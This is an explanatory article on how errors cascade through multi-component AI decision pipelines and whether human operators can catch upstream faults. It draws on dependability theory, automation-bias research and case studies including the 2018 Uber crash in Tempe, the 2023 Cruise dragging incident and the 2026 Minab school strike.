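# Error cascades in AI decision pipelines, and whether operators can detect upstream faults

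## What is an AI decision pipeline, and what is an upstream fault?

An AI decision pipeline is a chain of software components in which each component uses the output of earlier ones, and the last produces a decision or a recommendation. Banks, hospitals, carmakers and armed forces all use such chains, because few practical decisions involve only a single task. Loan software has to find the applicant's income on a scanned page before it can predict whether the applicant will repay. A self-driving car has to detect a pedestrian before it can plan a path around her. Some pipelines are long. *Feature Interactions on Steroids* (Kästner, Kang and Apel, 2021) gives the example of Apollo, the Chinese company Baidu's driving system, which combines 18 machine-learned models (programs that get their behaviour from training examples instead of hand-written rules).

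Splitting the work lets separate teams build, test and reuse the parts, but it also means that a mistake near the start affects the input to every later part. Many pipelines end with a person who can reject the recommendation, but that person can guard against an early mistake only if they can notice it.

### An invented example

Suppose a military base watches its approach road with a camera and a radar. A farmer drives up the road in a flatbed lorry carrying a bundle of irrigation pipes.

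An image classifier labels the vehicle in the camera picture and gives the label a confidence score. Its output is "rocket launcher, 0.81".

A situation-assessment component combines that label with other data. The radar track shows that the vehicle has left the road and stopped in a field within rocket range of the base. A register of the army's own vehicles lists no launcher in the area. The component outputs "hostile launcher, preparing to fire, threat high".

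A planner then compares the possible responses, such as sending a patrol, sounding the shelter alarm or firing, and recommends firing on the vehicle within three minutes. The recommendation goes to the operator, the person who can accept, change or stop it before anyone acts. The operator's screen shows a red marker on a map, the threat level, the recommended action, and buttons to approve or reject it.

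A *component* is a part of the pipeline with its own task, such as the classifier, the situation assessment or the planner. A component need not be a learned model. The vehicle register is also a component, and an out-of-date entry in it could do as much damage as a bad label. An *intermediate output* is what a component passes on before the final recommendation, in this case the label or the threat judgement. *Upstream* and *downstream* mean earlier and later in the pipeline than a given component, so the situation assessment is downstream of the classifier and upstream of the planner.

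A *hand-off* is the point at which one component passes its output to the next, and the form in which it does so. The form matters because information can be lost. The classifier reduces an image of several million pixels to two words and a number, which it passes to the situation assessment. If the situation assessment uses only the words, the number is lost too, and the planner receives no indication of any doubt about the label.

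Kästner and colleagues describe a real photo-captioning system with hand-offs of this sort. An object detector turns the photograph into a list of object names with confidence scores. A language model, which does not receive the photograph, turns the list into 500 candidate sentences, each with a score for how much it resembles a typical caption. A ranker then compares the sentences with the original photograph and picks the best match. For one photograph, the detector listed a blender that was not there, with fairly low confidence, and the final caption was "A blender sitting on top of a cake". The ranker picked that sentence even though it had the photograph, so giving a later component the raw data does not guarantee that it will correct an earlier error.

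### Fault, error and failure

Dependable computing, the branch of engineering concerned with systems that people can justifiably trust, distinguishes between "fault", "error" and "failure", which everyday speech uses more or less interchangeably. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) gives the standard definitions. A failure is an event in which the service a system delivers departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's total state, hidden or visible to users, that may lead to a failure. A fault is the "adjudged or hypothesized cause" of an error.

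In the example, the fault is that the classifier's training data held almost no pictures of lorries loaded with pipes. The error is the label "rocket launcher". The failure is a shot fired at a farmer. If the operator rejects the recommendation, the fault and the error remain, but there is no failure.

The gap in the training data had been there since the developers trained the classifier. Avižienis and colleagues call a fault dormant until some input activates it, and the first lorry carrying pipes activated this one. Months of correct labels are therefore weak evidence that a classifier has no such fault if no input in those months would have activated it. Many errors also cause no failure. Another part of the system may block them, the wrong value may never be needed, or a newer value may overwrite it. If the camera had captured the lorry from the side a second later, a corrected label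 might have replaced the wrong one before the situation assessment ran.

Whether something counts as a fault, an error or a failure depends on where one draws the boundary of the system. A wrong label is a failure of the classifier, whose service is to deliver labels, but it is an external fault for the situation-assessment component that uses it. Avižienis and colleagues describe propagation this way, with the failure of one component becoming an external fault for the component that depends on it. To study what reaches the operator, it is simplest to draw the boundary around the whole pipeline, including the operator. A wrong intermediate output is then always an error, and only a wrong final decision or action is a failure. An *upstream fault* is a fault in an early component or its data whose effects the operator meets only in later outputs. An *error cascade* is the passage of the resulting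 error from one component to the next until it affects the final decision.

Often no single component is to blame for a cascade. In the taxonomy, an external fault can harm a system only if that system has a vulnerability, which is an internal fault that allows the external one to cause harm. A situation-assessment component that discards the 0.81 confidence score and treats every label as certain has such a vulnerability. The cascade in the example required both the bad label and a component that ignored the label's uncertainty.

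Faults are even harder to identify in learned components. For an ordinary program, as Kästner and colleagues explain, a specification determines whether an output is right for a given input, and any wrong output is a bug. Nobody can write such a specification for "looks like a rocket launcher", so developers train a model instead. They expect some wrong answers and judge the model by its accuracy over many examples. A classifier that mislabels one vehicle in fifty may meet the army's requirements. If it then mislabels the pipes, people have to judge afterwards whether the fault was in the classifier or in the decision to let a classifier with 98% accuracy feed a weapon. The definition allows for either, since Avižienis and colleagues accept that a system can meet its written specification and still fail its users, in which case the fault lies in the specification. The wrong label can start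 a cascade wherever the fault lies.

### Which tasks the pipeline has taken over

*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) provides a common way to describe what a machine does and what it leaves to a person. The model was meant to give designers an objective basis for deciding which functions of a system to automate, and how far. It has four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying it out. Designers can automate each to a different degree, from fully manual to fully automatic.

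| Function | What performs it in the example | The operator's part |
|---|---|---|
| Acquiring information | Camera, radar, vehicle register, image classifier | None |
| Analysing information | Situation-assessment component | None |
| Selecting a decision | Planner, which proposes one action | Approves or rejects |
| Carrying it out | Weapon system | None after approval |

The classifier is listed under acquisition because it supplies the rest of the pipeline with information about what is on the road. But it also does some analysis, since a label is an inference from pixels. Displaying "rocket launcher" the same way as the radar position makes it easy for the operator to mistake a guess for an observation.

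The table also shows that "a human approves every action" can describe a system in which the operator takes part in only one of the four functions. The operator receives a recommendation based on information that software has already gathered and interpreted. An operator who also looked through the camera would have the same formal authority but a much better chance of using it effectively.

### Why a coherent recommendation can still be wrong

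One way the base's system might go wrong is that a bug in the planner produces a recommendation to fire, even though the classifier has correctly labelled the vehicle a flatbed lorry and the situation assessment has correctly rated it a harmless civilian. The screen then shows a civilian lorry, a low threat and a recommendation to fire. An attentive operator needs no special knowledge to stop this, because the recommendation clashes with the information beside it.

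In the case with the upstream fault, the screen shows a hostile launcher, a high threat and a recommendation to fire, all consistent with one another. The planner may have worked correctly, since firing could well be the right response to a hostile launcher that is about to fire. An operator who checked the planner's reasoning step by step would find nothing wrong with it and might become more confident.

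Kästner and colleagues give a more everyday example. Suppose one program computes a taxpayer's income, another computes the deductions that depend on it, and a third writes the tax return. If the income is wrong, the deductions will be wrong too, even though the other two programs "work correctly for the inputs they were given". Checking the deductions against the stated income would not reveal the mistake, so someone would have to check the income against the payslips.

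The photograph is the underlying evidence here, as the payslips were in the loan example, but the operator's screen does not show it. The screen can also mislead because the vehicle's identity, the threat level and the recommended action look like three findings that support one another. All three rest on one reading of one photograph, so their agreement adds no evidence that the vehicle is a launcher.

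Old data can produce the same effect even when every label is correct. Avižienis and colleagues distinguish failures of content from failures of timing, in which information arrives too early or too late. A correct label that takes four minutes to arrive may describe a vehicle that has since driven off and been replaced by another. To notice this, the operator would need the label's *provenance*, a record of where it came from, when the system collected it and what processed it.

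A *monitor* is software that checks components while the system runs and can warn of suspected faults. It can err by warning when nothing has failed or by giving no warning when something has. Avižienis and colleagues use *unsignalled* for a failure that occurs without a warning and *latent* for an error that is present but undetected. Without a working monitor, the operator at the base faces a latent error behind a recommendation that looks clear and well supported.

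### Automation bias

*Automation bias* is the tendency to follow an automated recommendation despite available evidence against it, or to miss a problem because the automation did not report it. The psychologist Linda Skitka, in *Automation*, a report to NASA's Ames Research Center, calls these commission errors and omission errors. Commission errors also include acting on wrong advice without checking it against other information. Parasuraman and Manzey's review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), also attributes both kinds of error to automation bias when decision aids are imperfect.

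One weak classifier can lead to either mistake. If it labels a farm lorry a launcher, the operator may approve an attack that the photograph would have ruled out. If it labels a launcher a farm lorry, the threat level stays low, the planner recommends nothing, and the operator gets no message to approve or reject. This omission error is therefore harder to guard against with an approval step.

The definition applies only when contrary evidence is available to the operator. In Skitka's laboratory tasks, that evidence was on the same screen as the advice, and participants knew that their other instruments were always accurate. An operator who ignores such evidence shows automation bias. An operator who sees only the red marker and the threat level may approve the same wrong action without bias, because they have no contrary evidence. Training operators to be more sceptical can help when they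 overlook or discount evidence, but it cannot help them use a photograph that the system never displayed.

### Why monitoring suits people badly

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that designers were leaving people with the wrong job. She observed that designers automate a task because they think the human operator is unreliable, then ask the same operator to make sure the automation is working. She wrote mainly about industrial process plants, with some examples from aircraft.

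Part of her argument is about attention. Laboratory studies of vigilance had found that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual watch for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. An alarm can monitor the source instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm stops working. Making operators keep a written log does not solve this either, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

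The rest of Bainbridge's argument would hold even for an operator who never tired. If designers can fully specify a decision, a computer can make it faster than a person, using more factors and more exact criteria, so no person can check in real time that the computer is following its rules. The operator can only judge whether the result seems acceptable. If the designers chose a computer because human judgement was not good enough for the task, it is unclear why human judgement should prevail when the two disagree. Bainbridge called the monitor's task impossible. She added that automatic control can hide a failure by compensating for it, so operators see the trend only once it is beyond control.

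Forty years later, Mica Endsley, a human factors specialist writing in *Ergonomics* (2023), found the warnings still pertinent to AI and thought that AI's focus on cognitive tasks had added new difficulties. But the argument is stronger in some cases than in others. The half-hour limit applies to watching screens on which little happens, whereas an operator who receives a recommendation every minute lacks time. The claim that a person cannot check the computer is most convincing for the planner, which may weigh dozens of factors at once, and much less convincing for the classifier. Most people can tell irrigation pipes from rockets in a clear photograph within seconds, without knowing how the classifier works, provided they receive the photograph with the recommendation.

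## How does one component's error reach the final decision?

A component can give a wrong output because it received a wrong input and did not correct it, or because it received a correct input and made a mistake of its own. Its output error rate is the sum of the two:

output error rate = (input error rate × transmission rate) + (share of correct inputs × own error rate)

A component's *transmission rate* is the probability that its output is wrong when its input is wrong. Its *own error rate* is the same probability when its input is correct. In 2001, Hiller, Jhumka and Suri introduced a similar measure for software, "error permeability", in *An Approach for Analysing the Propagation of Data Errors in Software*. It describes how readily a program module lets data errors through. They used it to find the modules most exposed to errors from elsewhere and to decide where to put error checks.

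### A worked example

Suppose testers have measured the components of the military base's pipeline, leaving out the operator for now. The classifier mislabels 10% of vehicles. The situation assessment is wrong in 70% of cases after a wrong label and in 5% after a right one. The recommended action is wrong in 80% of cases after a wrong assessment and in 2% after a right one.

The share of wrong assessments is then 0.10 × 0.70 + 0.90 × 0.05, or 11.5%. The share of wrong actions is 0.115 × 0.80 + 0.885 × 0.02, or about 11.0%.

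A cruder estimate, from multiplying the three success rates (0.90 × 0.95 × 0.98), is that 16.2% of actions will be wrong. That would be correct if every error led to a wrong action, meaning transmission rates of 100%. In the example, some errors don't. The assessment stage may use the radar track to determine that a supposed launcher is harmless, or the planner may pick a suitable action for the wrong reasons.

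The formula also shows how much the base would gain from improving each part.

| Change to the pipeline | Wrong actions |
|---|---|
| None | 11.0% |
| Halve the planner's own error rate, to 1% | 10.1% |
| Halve the assessment's own error rate, to 2.5% | 9.2% |
| Halve the classifier's error rate, to 5% | 8.4% |
| Halve the assessment's transmission rate, to 35% | 8.2% |
| Halve the planner's transmission rate, to 40% | 6.4% |
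| Install a perfect classifier | 5.9% |

Halving the classifier's error rate removes less than a quarter of the wrong actions. A wrong label raises the chance of a wrong assessment from 5% to 70%, or 65 percentage points, and a wrong assessment raises the chance of a wrong action by 78 points. Multiplying 0.65 by 0.78 gives about 0.51, so each percentage point of classifier error adds about half a point of wrong actions. *ReCAPA* (2026), which proposes a way to reduce cascading failures in multi-step tasks, measures the same kind of difference. Its "error propagation rate" is the probability of an error a given number of steps after a first error, minus the probability in comparable cases without that first error.

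Apart from a perfect classifier, the most effective change in the table is a planner that handles wrong assessments better, for example by choosing actions that suit several situations. Sending a patrol to look at the vehicle is tolerable whether it is a launcher or a farm lorry, whereas firing is right only if it is a launcher.

Measured rates can differ greatly from these invented ones. *CoCoReviewBench* (2026), a benchmark for AI systems that review scientific papers, includes an analysis of errors in the pipeline that produced it. In the part that handles exchanges between reviewers and authors, the final adjudication step had an error rate of 31.4% when the earlier steps had made no mistakes and 47.5% when they had. Errors did propagate, but only 15.7% of the adjudication errors, counted in words, came from entries with an upstream problem. Perfecting the earlier steps would have helped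 little, because the last step made so many mistakes on its own. The gap between the two error rates may also overstate the effect of upstream errors, since entries that cause errors in the early steps may also be harder to adjudicate.

The formula is exact for a single hand-off. Applying it across several hand-offs assumes that the planner's rates depend only on whether the assessment is wrong, not on why. Heavy rain could violate this assumption by degrading the camera picture and the radar track at the same time. The 70% also averages over mistakes that differ greatly in importance. Mistaking a farm lorry for a removal van changes nothing, but mistaking it for a rocket launcher may get the driver killed. If the classifier makes more dangerous mistakes and fewer harmless ones, wrong actions will increase even if its accuracy stays at 90%.

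### Uncertainty lost at the hand-off

One reason for high transmission rates is that components pass on their conclusions without the uncertainty behind them. Suppose a checkpoint classifier gives a 55% probability that a vehicle is a truck and 45% that it is an ambulance, but passes on only the label "truck". A microphone then picks up a sound that is three times as likely to come from an ambulance as from a truck.

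Bayes' rule, the standard way to update a probability, multiplies the odds by the strength of the new evidence. The odds of truck against ambulance were 55 to 45. The sound is three times as likely if the vehicle is an ambulance, so the odds become 55 to 135. The probability of a truck falls to 55/190, or about 29%, and "ambulance" becomes the better answer. But if the situation assessment treats "truck" as certain, the probability of an ambulance is zero, and it stays zero even if the new evidence is a thousand times as likely with an ambulance.

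In 2006 the computer scientists Jenny Finkel, Christopher Manning and Andrew Ng proposed a remedy for error cascades in pipelines that analyse language. They treated the whole pipeline as one probability model and used random sampling to find the most likely final output. The first component samples an output according to the probabilities it assigns. Each later component does the same, using the previous component's sample as input. The method repeats this process many times and selects the most frequent final output.

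At the checkpoint, about 55 runs in 100 would start from "truck" and 45 from "ambulance". To use the sound fully, the pipeline would also have to give more weight to the runs whose label fits the sound, because counting all runs equally would leave the odds at 55 to 45.

The main drawback of sampling is computing time, because a hundred samples require running every later component a hundred times. A pipeline could instead pass on every candidate with its probability, but ten candidates at each of three stages produce 1,000 combinations. Both methods also need components that give reliable probabilities.

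*The Impact of Class Uncertainty Propagation in Perception-Based Motion Planning* (Shah, Ivanovic and colleagues, 2026) tested whether information about uncertainty helps a self-driving vehicle's planner. It compared two programs that predict where other road users will go. Their designs are nearly the same, but one, HAICU, also takes in the probability that an object belongs to each class, such as car or pedestrian. The researchers connected each program to the same planner and ran it in a driving simulation. With predictions eight seconds ahead, the planner's overall driving score was 0.79 with HAICU and 0.55 with the other program. The gap was smaller with three-second predictions, at 0.72 against 0.64.

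These results are less direct support for passing on uncertainty than they seem. The driving simulation supplied no class probabilities, so HAICU used them only during training. A crude baseline that assumed every road user would keep its current speed and direction also scored 0.72 at eight seconds, well above the program without class probabilities. HAICU's best guesses at eight seconds were further from the truth than that program's, but its uncertainty estimates fitted the actual outcomes better, and the planner relied on those estimates to keep a safe distance.

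A pipeline may misreport its uncertainty even when every component reports its own correctly. A component is *calibrated* if its stated probabilities match what happens, so that its 95% intervals contain the true value 95% of the time. *Marginal Calibration Does Not Compose* (Baral, 2026) simulates a robot crossing the path of a moving obstacle. The robot has two calibrated components. One estimates the obstacle's position, with a standard deviation (a typical size of error) of 0.3 metres, and the other estimates its velocity, with a standard deviation of 0.2 metres per second. To predict the obstacle's position three seconds ahead, the robot adds three times the velocity to the position.

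If the position and speed errors are independent, the standard deviation of the prediction is √(0.3² + (3 × 0.2)²), or 0.67 metres. But the errors may be correlated, so that when the obstacle's position is estimated too far ahead, its speed is usually estimated too high. With a correlation of 0.9, the standard deviation is 0.88 metres. A planner that treated the errors as independent therefore underestimated the uncertainty. Its 95% intervals contained the true position only 86.5% of the time, and the robot had 39.7 collisions per 10,000 trials, compared with 8.7 when the planner used the true correlation.

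Somebody has to measure the two components' errors jointly, because their reports are identical whether or not the errors go together, and a better way of combining the reports would not help. In Baral's simulation, 250 joint measurements were usually enough to bring the intervals within two percentage points of 95%. A planner without such data can assume the worst case, which kept collisions low. But when the errors tended to cancel, this assumption made the robot stand still for about twice as long as it did with a planner using the true correlation. Baral studied only two components with simple, bell-shaped errors, so the collision figures illustrate the mechanism but do not show how large the effect would be in real robots.

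Handling uncertainty takes a lot of computation, so it makes sense for a pipeline to focus on the uncertainty that could change its decision. *Not All Uncertainty Matters* (2026) describes a driving system that samples plausible versions of the scene, within a fixed limit on computation, and estimates how much the plan would improve if the uncertainty were resolved. If guards at the checkpoint would wave through both a truck and an ambulance, a 55% to 45% split between the two does not matter.

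### Amplification and absorption

The transmission formula treats every output as right or wrong, but many intermediate outputs are numbers, and numerical errors can grow or shrink from one component to the next. If a radar's bearing is off by one degree, a vehicle ten kilometres away appears about 175 metres from its true position.

*Exactness at Inference* (2026) gives an upper limit on such errors. Let e_k be the error after stage k, ε_k the most that stage k adds by itself, and L_k the most by which it multiplies the error it receives. Then:

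e_k ≤ ε_k + L_k × e_(k−1)

Suppose each of three stages adds at most one metre of error and at most doubles the error it receives. The total error is then at most one metre after the first stage, three after the second and seven after the third. Four of those seven metres come from the first stage, because the two later stages each double its one-metre error. If each stage instead halved the error it received, the total after three stages would be at most 1.75 metres. These are worst cases, and real errors may partly cancel.

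An error's effect can also fade as new data replace old. *A Computationally Efficient Learning of Artificial Intelligence System Reliability Considering Error Propagation* (2026) models this in self-driving vehicles. In the model, an error in one module immediately raises the error rate in the next, and the effect then decays exponentially because the vehicle acts mainly on its most recent input. At a decay rate of 0.5 per second, for example, the effect would halve about every 1.4 seconds.

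The model assumes this decay, and the assumption suits some pipelines much better than others. A car that brakes for a pedestrian who is not there can release the brake a moment later, but the base cannot take back a shot. Fresh data also don't help if a component keeps using an old conclusion, as a tracker would if it identified a vehicle at first sighting and ignored every later picture.

### Hidden dependencies

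How well a learned component handles errors in its input depends partly on its training data. Suppose the base's developers trained the situation assessment on hand-checked vehicle labels. Tests on similar data would measure its own error rate of 5% but not the 70%. It would first receive the classifier's mistakes in service, without having been trained on labels that contradict the radar.

A downstream model trained on the classifier's real output, including its mistakes, may learn which labels are unreliable. Kästner and colleagues point out that some models learn to compensate for common mistakes in their inputs. However, these models also come to depend on those mistakes.

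In *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (2015), Sculley, Holt and colleagues described this problem from their experience at Google. They called it entanglement and summed it up as "Changing Anything Changes Everything". In one of their examples, a model has adapted to a miscalibrated input signal, so silently correcting the signal can suddenly make the model worse.

At the base, the classifier might give a score of 0.8 to vehicles that are launchers only 60% of the time, and the assessment component might have learned to treat that score as a 60% probability. If the classifier's developers correct the score to 0.6, the assessment component will treat it as a probability below 60% and may reject real launchers.

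The people who change a component may not know who uses it. Sculley and colleagues warned of "undeclared consumers", systems that take a model's output from a shared log or file without telling the model's owners. They also described "correction cascades", in which a team that needs a slightly different model trains a small correction on top of an existing one, and later teams add corrections to that correction. Eventually, improving any one of the models can harm the whole system. As a precaution, teams can keep a frozen version of each signal for downstream components until somebody has tested the new version, but the frozen version may go stale, and maintaining several versions takes work.

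Wu, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Fixes That Fail*, found that retraining the downstream components after every upstream change does not always solve the problem. They studied a system that detects cars and pedestrians with two cameras side by side. An upstream model estimates *disparity*, which is how far each point shifts between the left and right pictures. Near objects shift more than distant ones, so the system can convert disparity into distance and give the detectors a three-dimensional view.

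The researchers replaced the disparity model with one that had a lower average error (1.21 instead of 1.28) and retrained the detectors. Car detection got slightly worse, with average precision (higher is better) falling from 39.9 to 38.8 for one type of detector and from 33.6 to 32.8 for another. The new disparity model was more accurate at close range but less accurate at long range, and most of the cars were fairly far away, so the lower average error did not help the detectors.

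Pedestrian detection with the first type of detector fell further, from 34.4 to 27.6. This was odd, because the test counted only pedestrians within 20 metres, where the new disparity model was better. Wu and colleagues traced the fall to the detector's training, which also included distant pedestrians. Their outlines were now noisier, and this probably made it harder for the detector to learn the shape of a pedestrian at any distance. When they trained it on nearby pedestrians only, the new disparity model gave the better result, 34.2 against 30.5.

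The losses in car detection were only about one point, on one dataset, and upstream accuracy still matters, since the first car detector scored 68.1 with perfect disparities. But a small upstream improvement can shift errors to places where they do more harm, or remove an error that used to cancel another component's error. Nushi, Kamar and colleagues found a similar reversal in the photo-captioning pipeline, where correcting one list of detected objects made the caption worse (*On Human Intellect and Machine Failures*, 2017).

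### A new scanner at an eye hospital

Repairing one component can also work as well as its engineers hope. *Clinically applicable deep learning for diagnosis and referral in retinal disease* (De Fauw, Ledsam and colleagues, 2018) describes a two-stage system, developed with Moorfields Eye Hospital in London, that works from three-dimensional scans of the retina. The first component, a segmentation network, maps each scan by assigning every point to one of 15 classes, including types of tissue, signs of disease and flaws in the image. The second, a classification network, uses the map to recommend how urgently the patient needs a referral.

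On scans from the hospital's main type of scanner, the system recommended the wrong referral for 55 of 997 patients (5.5%). The two best of eight human experts had error rates of 6.7% and 6.8% when they used the scans alone.

The researchers then tried scans from a different manufacturer's machine, in which the same tissues look different. The segmentation network labeled the unfamiliar appearance as extra layers of retina, and the system's error rate on 116 patients was 46.6%. The system contained five copies of the segmentation network, and their maps of the new scans differed strongly from one another, which could have served as a warning.

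To repair the system, the researchers added 152 scans from the new machine to the segmentation network's training data and left the classification network unchanged. The error rate fell to 3.4%, or 4 patients out of 116. With so few patients, this rate does not differ significantly from the original 5.5%, but the improvement is good evidence that the fault was in the segmentation network. The classification network had presumably been giving reasonable recommendations based on maps that did not match the patients' retinas.

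The repair probably succeeded partly because of the form of the hand-off. The 15 classes mean the same thing whichever machine made the scan, and people had labelled the new training scans with the same classes. The retrained network therefore produced maps of a kind that the classification network could already process. The researchers had also trained the classification network on the segmentation network's own maps, so its training data included that network's ordinary mistakes.

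A smaller trial on a third make of scanner went less well. Retraining the segmentation network with six more scans reduced the error rate on 61 scans only from 16.4% to 9.8%.

On the main scanner, the two-stage system and a single network that went straight from scan to referral both had an error rate of 5.5%. The two-stage system was easier to repair because it needed no new scans with confirmed referral decisions. A single network would probably have needed them for retraining, and the original training had used 14,884 such scans.

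## What do documented failures show?

Published accounts of four failures are detailed enough to trace an error through a pipeline. Two involve self-driving cars that hit pedestrians in the United States, and two involve intelligence that the US military used during its 2026 war with Iran. The quality of the evidence varies widely. Federal investigators had the car's logs for the crash in Tempe, whereas what is publicly known about the near-boarding of a Chinese ship comes from CNN's anonymous sources.

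### Tempe, 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car from Uber's Advanced Technologies Group hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself at about 45 mph, with an Uber employee in the driver's seat to take over in an emergency. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) includes a log of how the system labelled the woman as the car approached.

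The car detected objects with radar, cameras and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. The perception component labelled each object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicyclist or "other". The next component predicted the object's path from its label and its tracking history, the places where the sensors had already detected it. The label determined the object's likely goal. For example, the system normally assumed that a vehicle in a traffic lane would continue along that lane. The planner then steered or braked to avoid the predicted path.

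The radar detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, about 350 feet (107 metres) ahead. The system's first error was to label her a vehicle, and it then changed the label repeatedly.

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and along the left lane |
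| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

Whenever the label changed, the prediction component discarded the woman's tracking history. Two of her positions a second apart would have shown that she was walking towards the car's lane, but after each change the component had only one position and could not work out her direction. It also had no goal assigned to an object labelled "other", so it treated the object as stationary.

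The labels also led to wrong predictions when they stayed the same for a moment. The component then had a short tracking history to use, but it treated any vehicle or bicycle as following its lane, so it predicted that the woman would travel alongside the car. Uber had not included crossing the road outside a crosswalk among the goals the system could assign to a pedestrian. Even so, a steady "pedestrian" label might have led to a correct prediction, because the component could calculate a crossing path from a pedestrian's measured speed.

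The sensors kept detecting the woman until the impact, so the system had the information it needed to predict her path. It lost that information when passing data from labelling to prediction.

The system recognised the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber feared that false alarms would make the car brake violently for no reason, so it had programmed the system to hold off braking for one second in any emergency that called for very hard braking. During that second, the system would check the hazard and look for another path, or the operator would take over. The operator got no alert when the second began. When it ended, braking within Uber's limits could no longer prevent the collision, so the system sounded an alert and planned a gentle slowdown. Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to make a collision less severe.

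The one-second delay probably mattered less than the bad predictions before it. Uber limited the car's deceleration to 7 metres per second squared and let it increase by only 5 metres per second squared each second, so the brakes needed 1.4 seconds to reach the maximum. Braking within these limits from 1.2 seconds before impact would have reduced the impact speed from 39 mph to between 30 and 35 mph, according to a rough calculation from the NTSB's figures. After the crash, Uber rewrote the software so that it kept an object's tracking history when the object's label changed and allowed for people crossing anywhere. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the new software recognised the pedestrian 88 metres away, 4.5 seconds before impact, and stopped the car in time. From that distance, a car travelling at 45 mph can stop with about a third of the permitted deceleration.

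A tablet in the car showed the operator the route and the car's movement, and the system reported no faults during the trip, so nothing drew her attention to the changing labels. But she could also look through the windscreen, and the NTSB found that she had a clear line of sight to the woman from the moment the radar detected the woman. When police later repeated the scene at the same time of night, with an officer in similar dark clothing, the driver in the test could see the officer from 637 feet (194 metres).

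Video from inside the car shows that the operator looked down towards the bottom of the centre console six seconds before impact and looked up about one second before it. She told investigators that she had been attending to the tablet, but its data showed no interaction at that time, and her phone account was streaming a television programme throughout the trip. The alert sounded 0.2 seconds before impact, and she turned the wheel 0.02 seconds before impact.

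The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause and concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. It also found that Uber's poor safety culture had contributed. The company had relied on the operator as its main protection in emergencies while weakening the other protections. In autumn 2017 it had reduced the crew from two people to one. It had also switched off Volvo's collision warning and automatic braking whenever Uber's system was driving, partly because the two systems' radars might interfere. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement, assuming that its sensors worked perfectly. Its automatic braking avoided the collision in 17 and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

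Uber had good reason to expect that operators would sometimes look away. Between April 2017 and February 2018, it caught 18 operators breaking its phone ban. This operator had already travelled the route 73 times with the system in control, which is close to the uneventful monitoring that Bainbridge warned about in 1983. Operators also told investigators that they routinely encountered pedestrians crossing outside crosswalks. If earlier encounters ended safely because an operator braked or the pedestrian got out of the way, the fault in the prediction component could have gone unnoticed.

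### San Francisco, 2023

On 2 October 2023 a car with a human driver hit a woman in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi hit her and stopped, then moved again with her trapped underneath and dragged her 20 feet (6 metres), according to the software engineer Dan Luu's notes on the investigation. She was injured but survived.

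Cruise hired the engineering consultancy Exponent to find the technical cause of the crash. Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* summarises the three errors Exponent identified. The system failed to detect where the woman was, misjudged which part of the car had hit her, and was wrong about the car's own position. Together these errors led the car to continue instead of making an emergency stop.

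The decisive hand-off was from assessing the collision to choosing what to do next. The system treated the crash as a side impact and started to pull over. Pulling over is reasonable after a minor side impact, since a stationary car can block traffic or an ambulance. The planner appears to have responded sensibly to an incorrect assessment of the collision.

Staying still would have been acceptable after either kind of collision. Waiting would only have blocked a lane if the car had been knocked on the side, whereas moving could kill someone underneath it. A rule that kept the car stationary until the system had established where the person was would have made a wrong assessment less likely to lead to a dangerous action, even with the same sensors. It would also have blocked lanes more often after harmless bumps, depending on how often the system was unsure.

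Nobody was on board the taxi to see the mistake. The operator in Tempe had a view of the road and a brake pedal but did not use them in time. A person in the taxi's driving seat would very likely have known that the car had just hit someone, and could have kept it still. The last chance to prevent the dragging came after the car first stopped, when the software alone decided whether it should move again.

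The California Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, according to Cruise's statement on the investigation. One reason was that Cruise had not disclosed, at a meeting the morning after the crash, that the car had moved forward again and dragged the woman. Without that information, officials could have taken the crash for an unavoidable collision started by another driver and missed the fault in Cruise's system that the second movement revealed.

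The evidence for this case is weaker than for Tempe because the company under investigation commissioned it. The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith (2024) pointed out that Quinn Emanuel's clients include both Cruise and General Motors, and that its report covers Cruise's internal discussions at length but not General Motors' own. The safety engineer Philip Koopman (2024), who analysed both the legal and technical reports, described the 109-page legal report as largely about who knew what and who told whom. The relevant document for the error cascade is Exponent's 86-page technical analysis, which Cruise released with redactions. A company has little reason to invent three errors in its own product, so the errors Exponent reported are fairly credible, but the redactions make it harder to judge whether there were others.

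### Minab, 2026

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, two American Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, southern Iran.

The reported death tolls differ. Bloomberg reported more than 150 people killed, including at least 123 children. In early April, Minab's prosecutor gave a final toll of 156, including 120 pupils, 26 teachers and one teacher's unborn child (DeCamp, 2026, *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms*). Airwars (2026), a group that tracks civilian casualties, counts at least 157 killed and 95 wounded. Iranian state media reported 168 children and 14 adults dead.

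The most detailed account of the targeting is *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg investigation published in the Los Angeles Times. It draws on anonymous officials, some of whom took part in the Pentagon's internal inquiry. By their account, the first error was a record that nobody had updated after the site changed. US intelligence had listed the site as part of a base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces. The land had once belonged to a military compound, but by 2017 walls and separate entrances divided the school from the base. A commercial satellite picture from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and playground markings.

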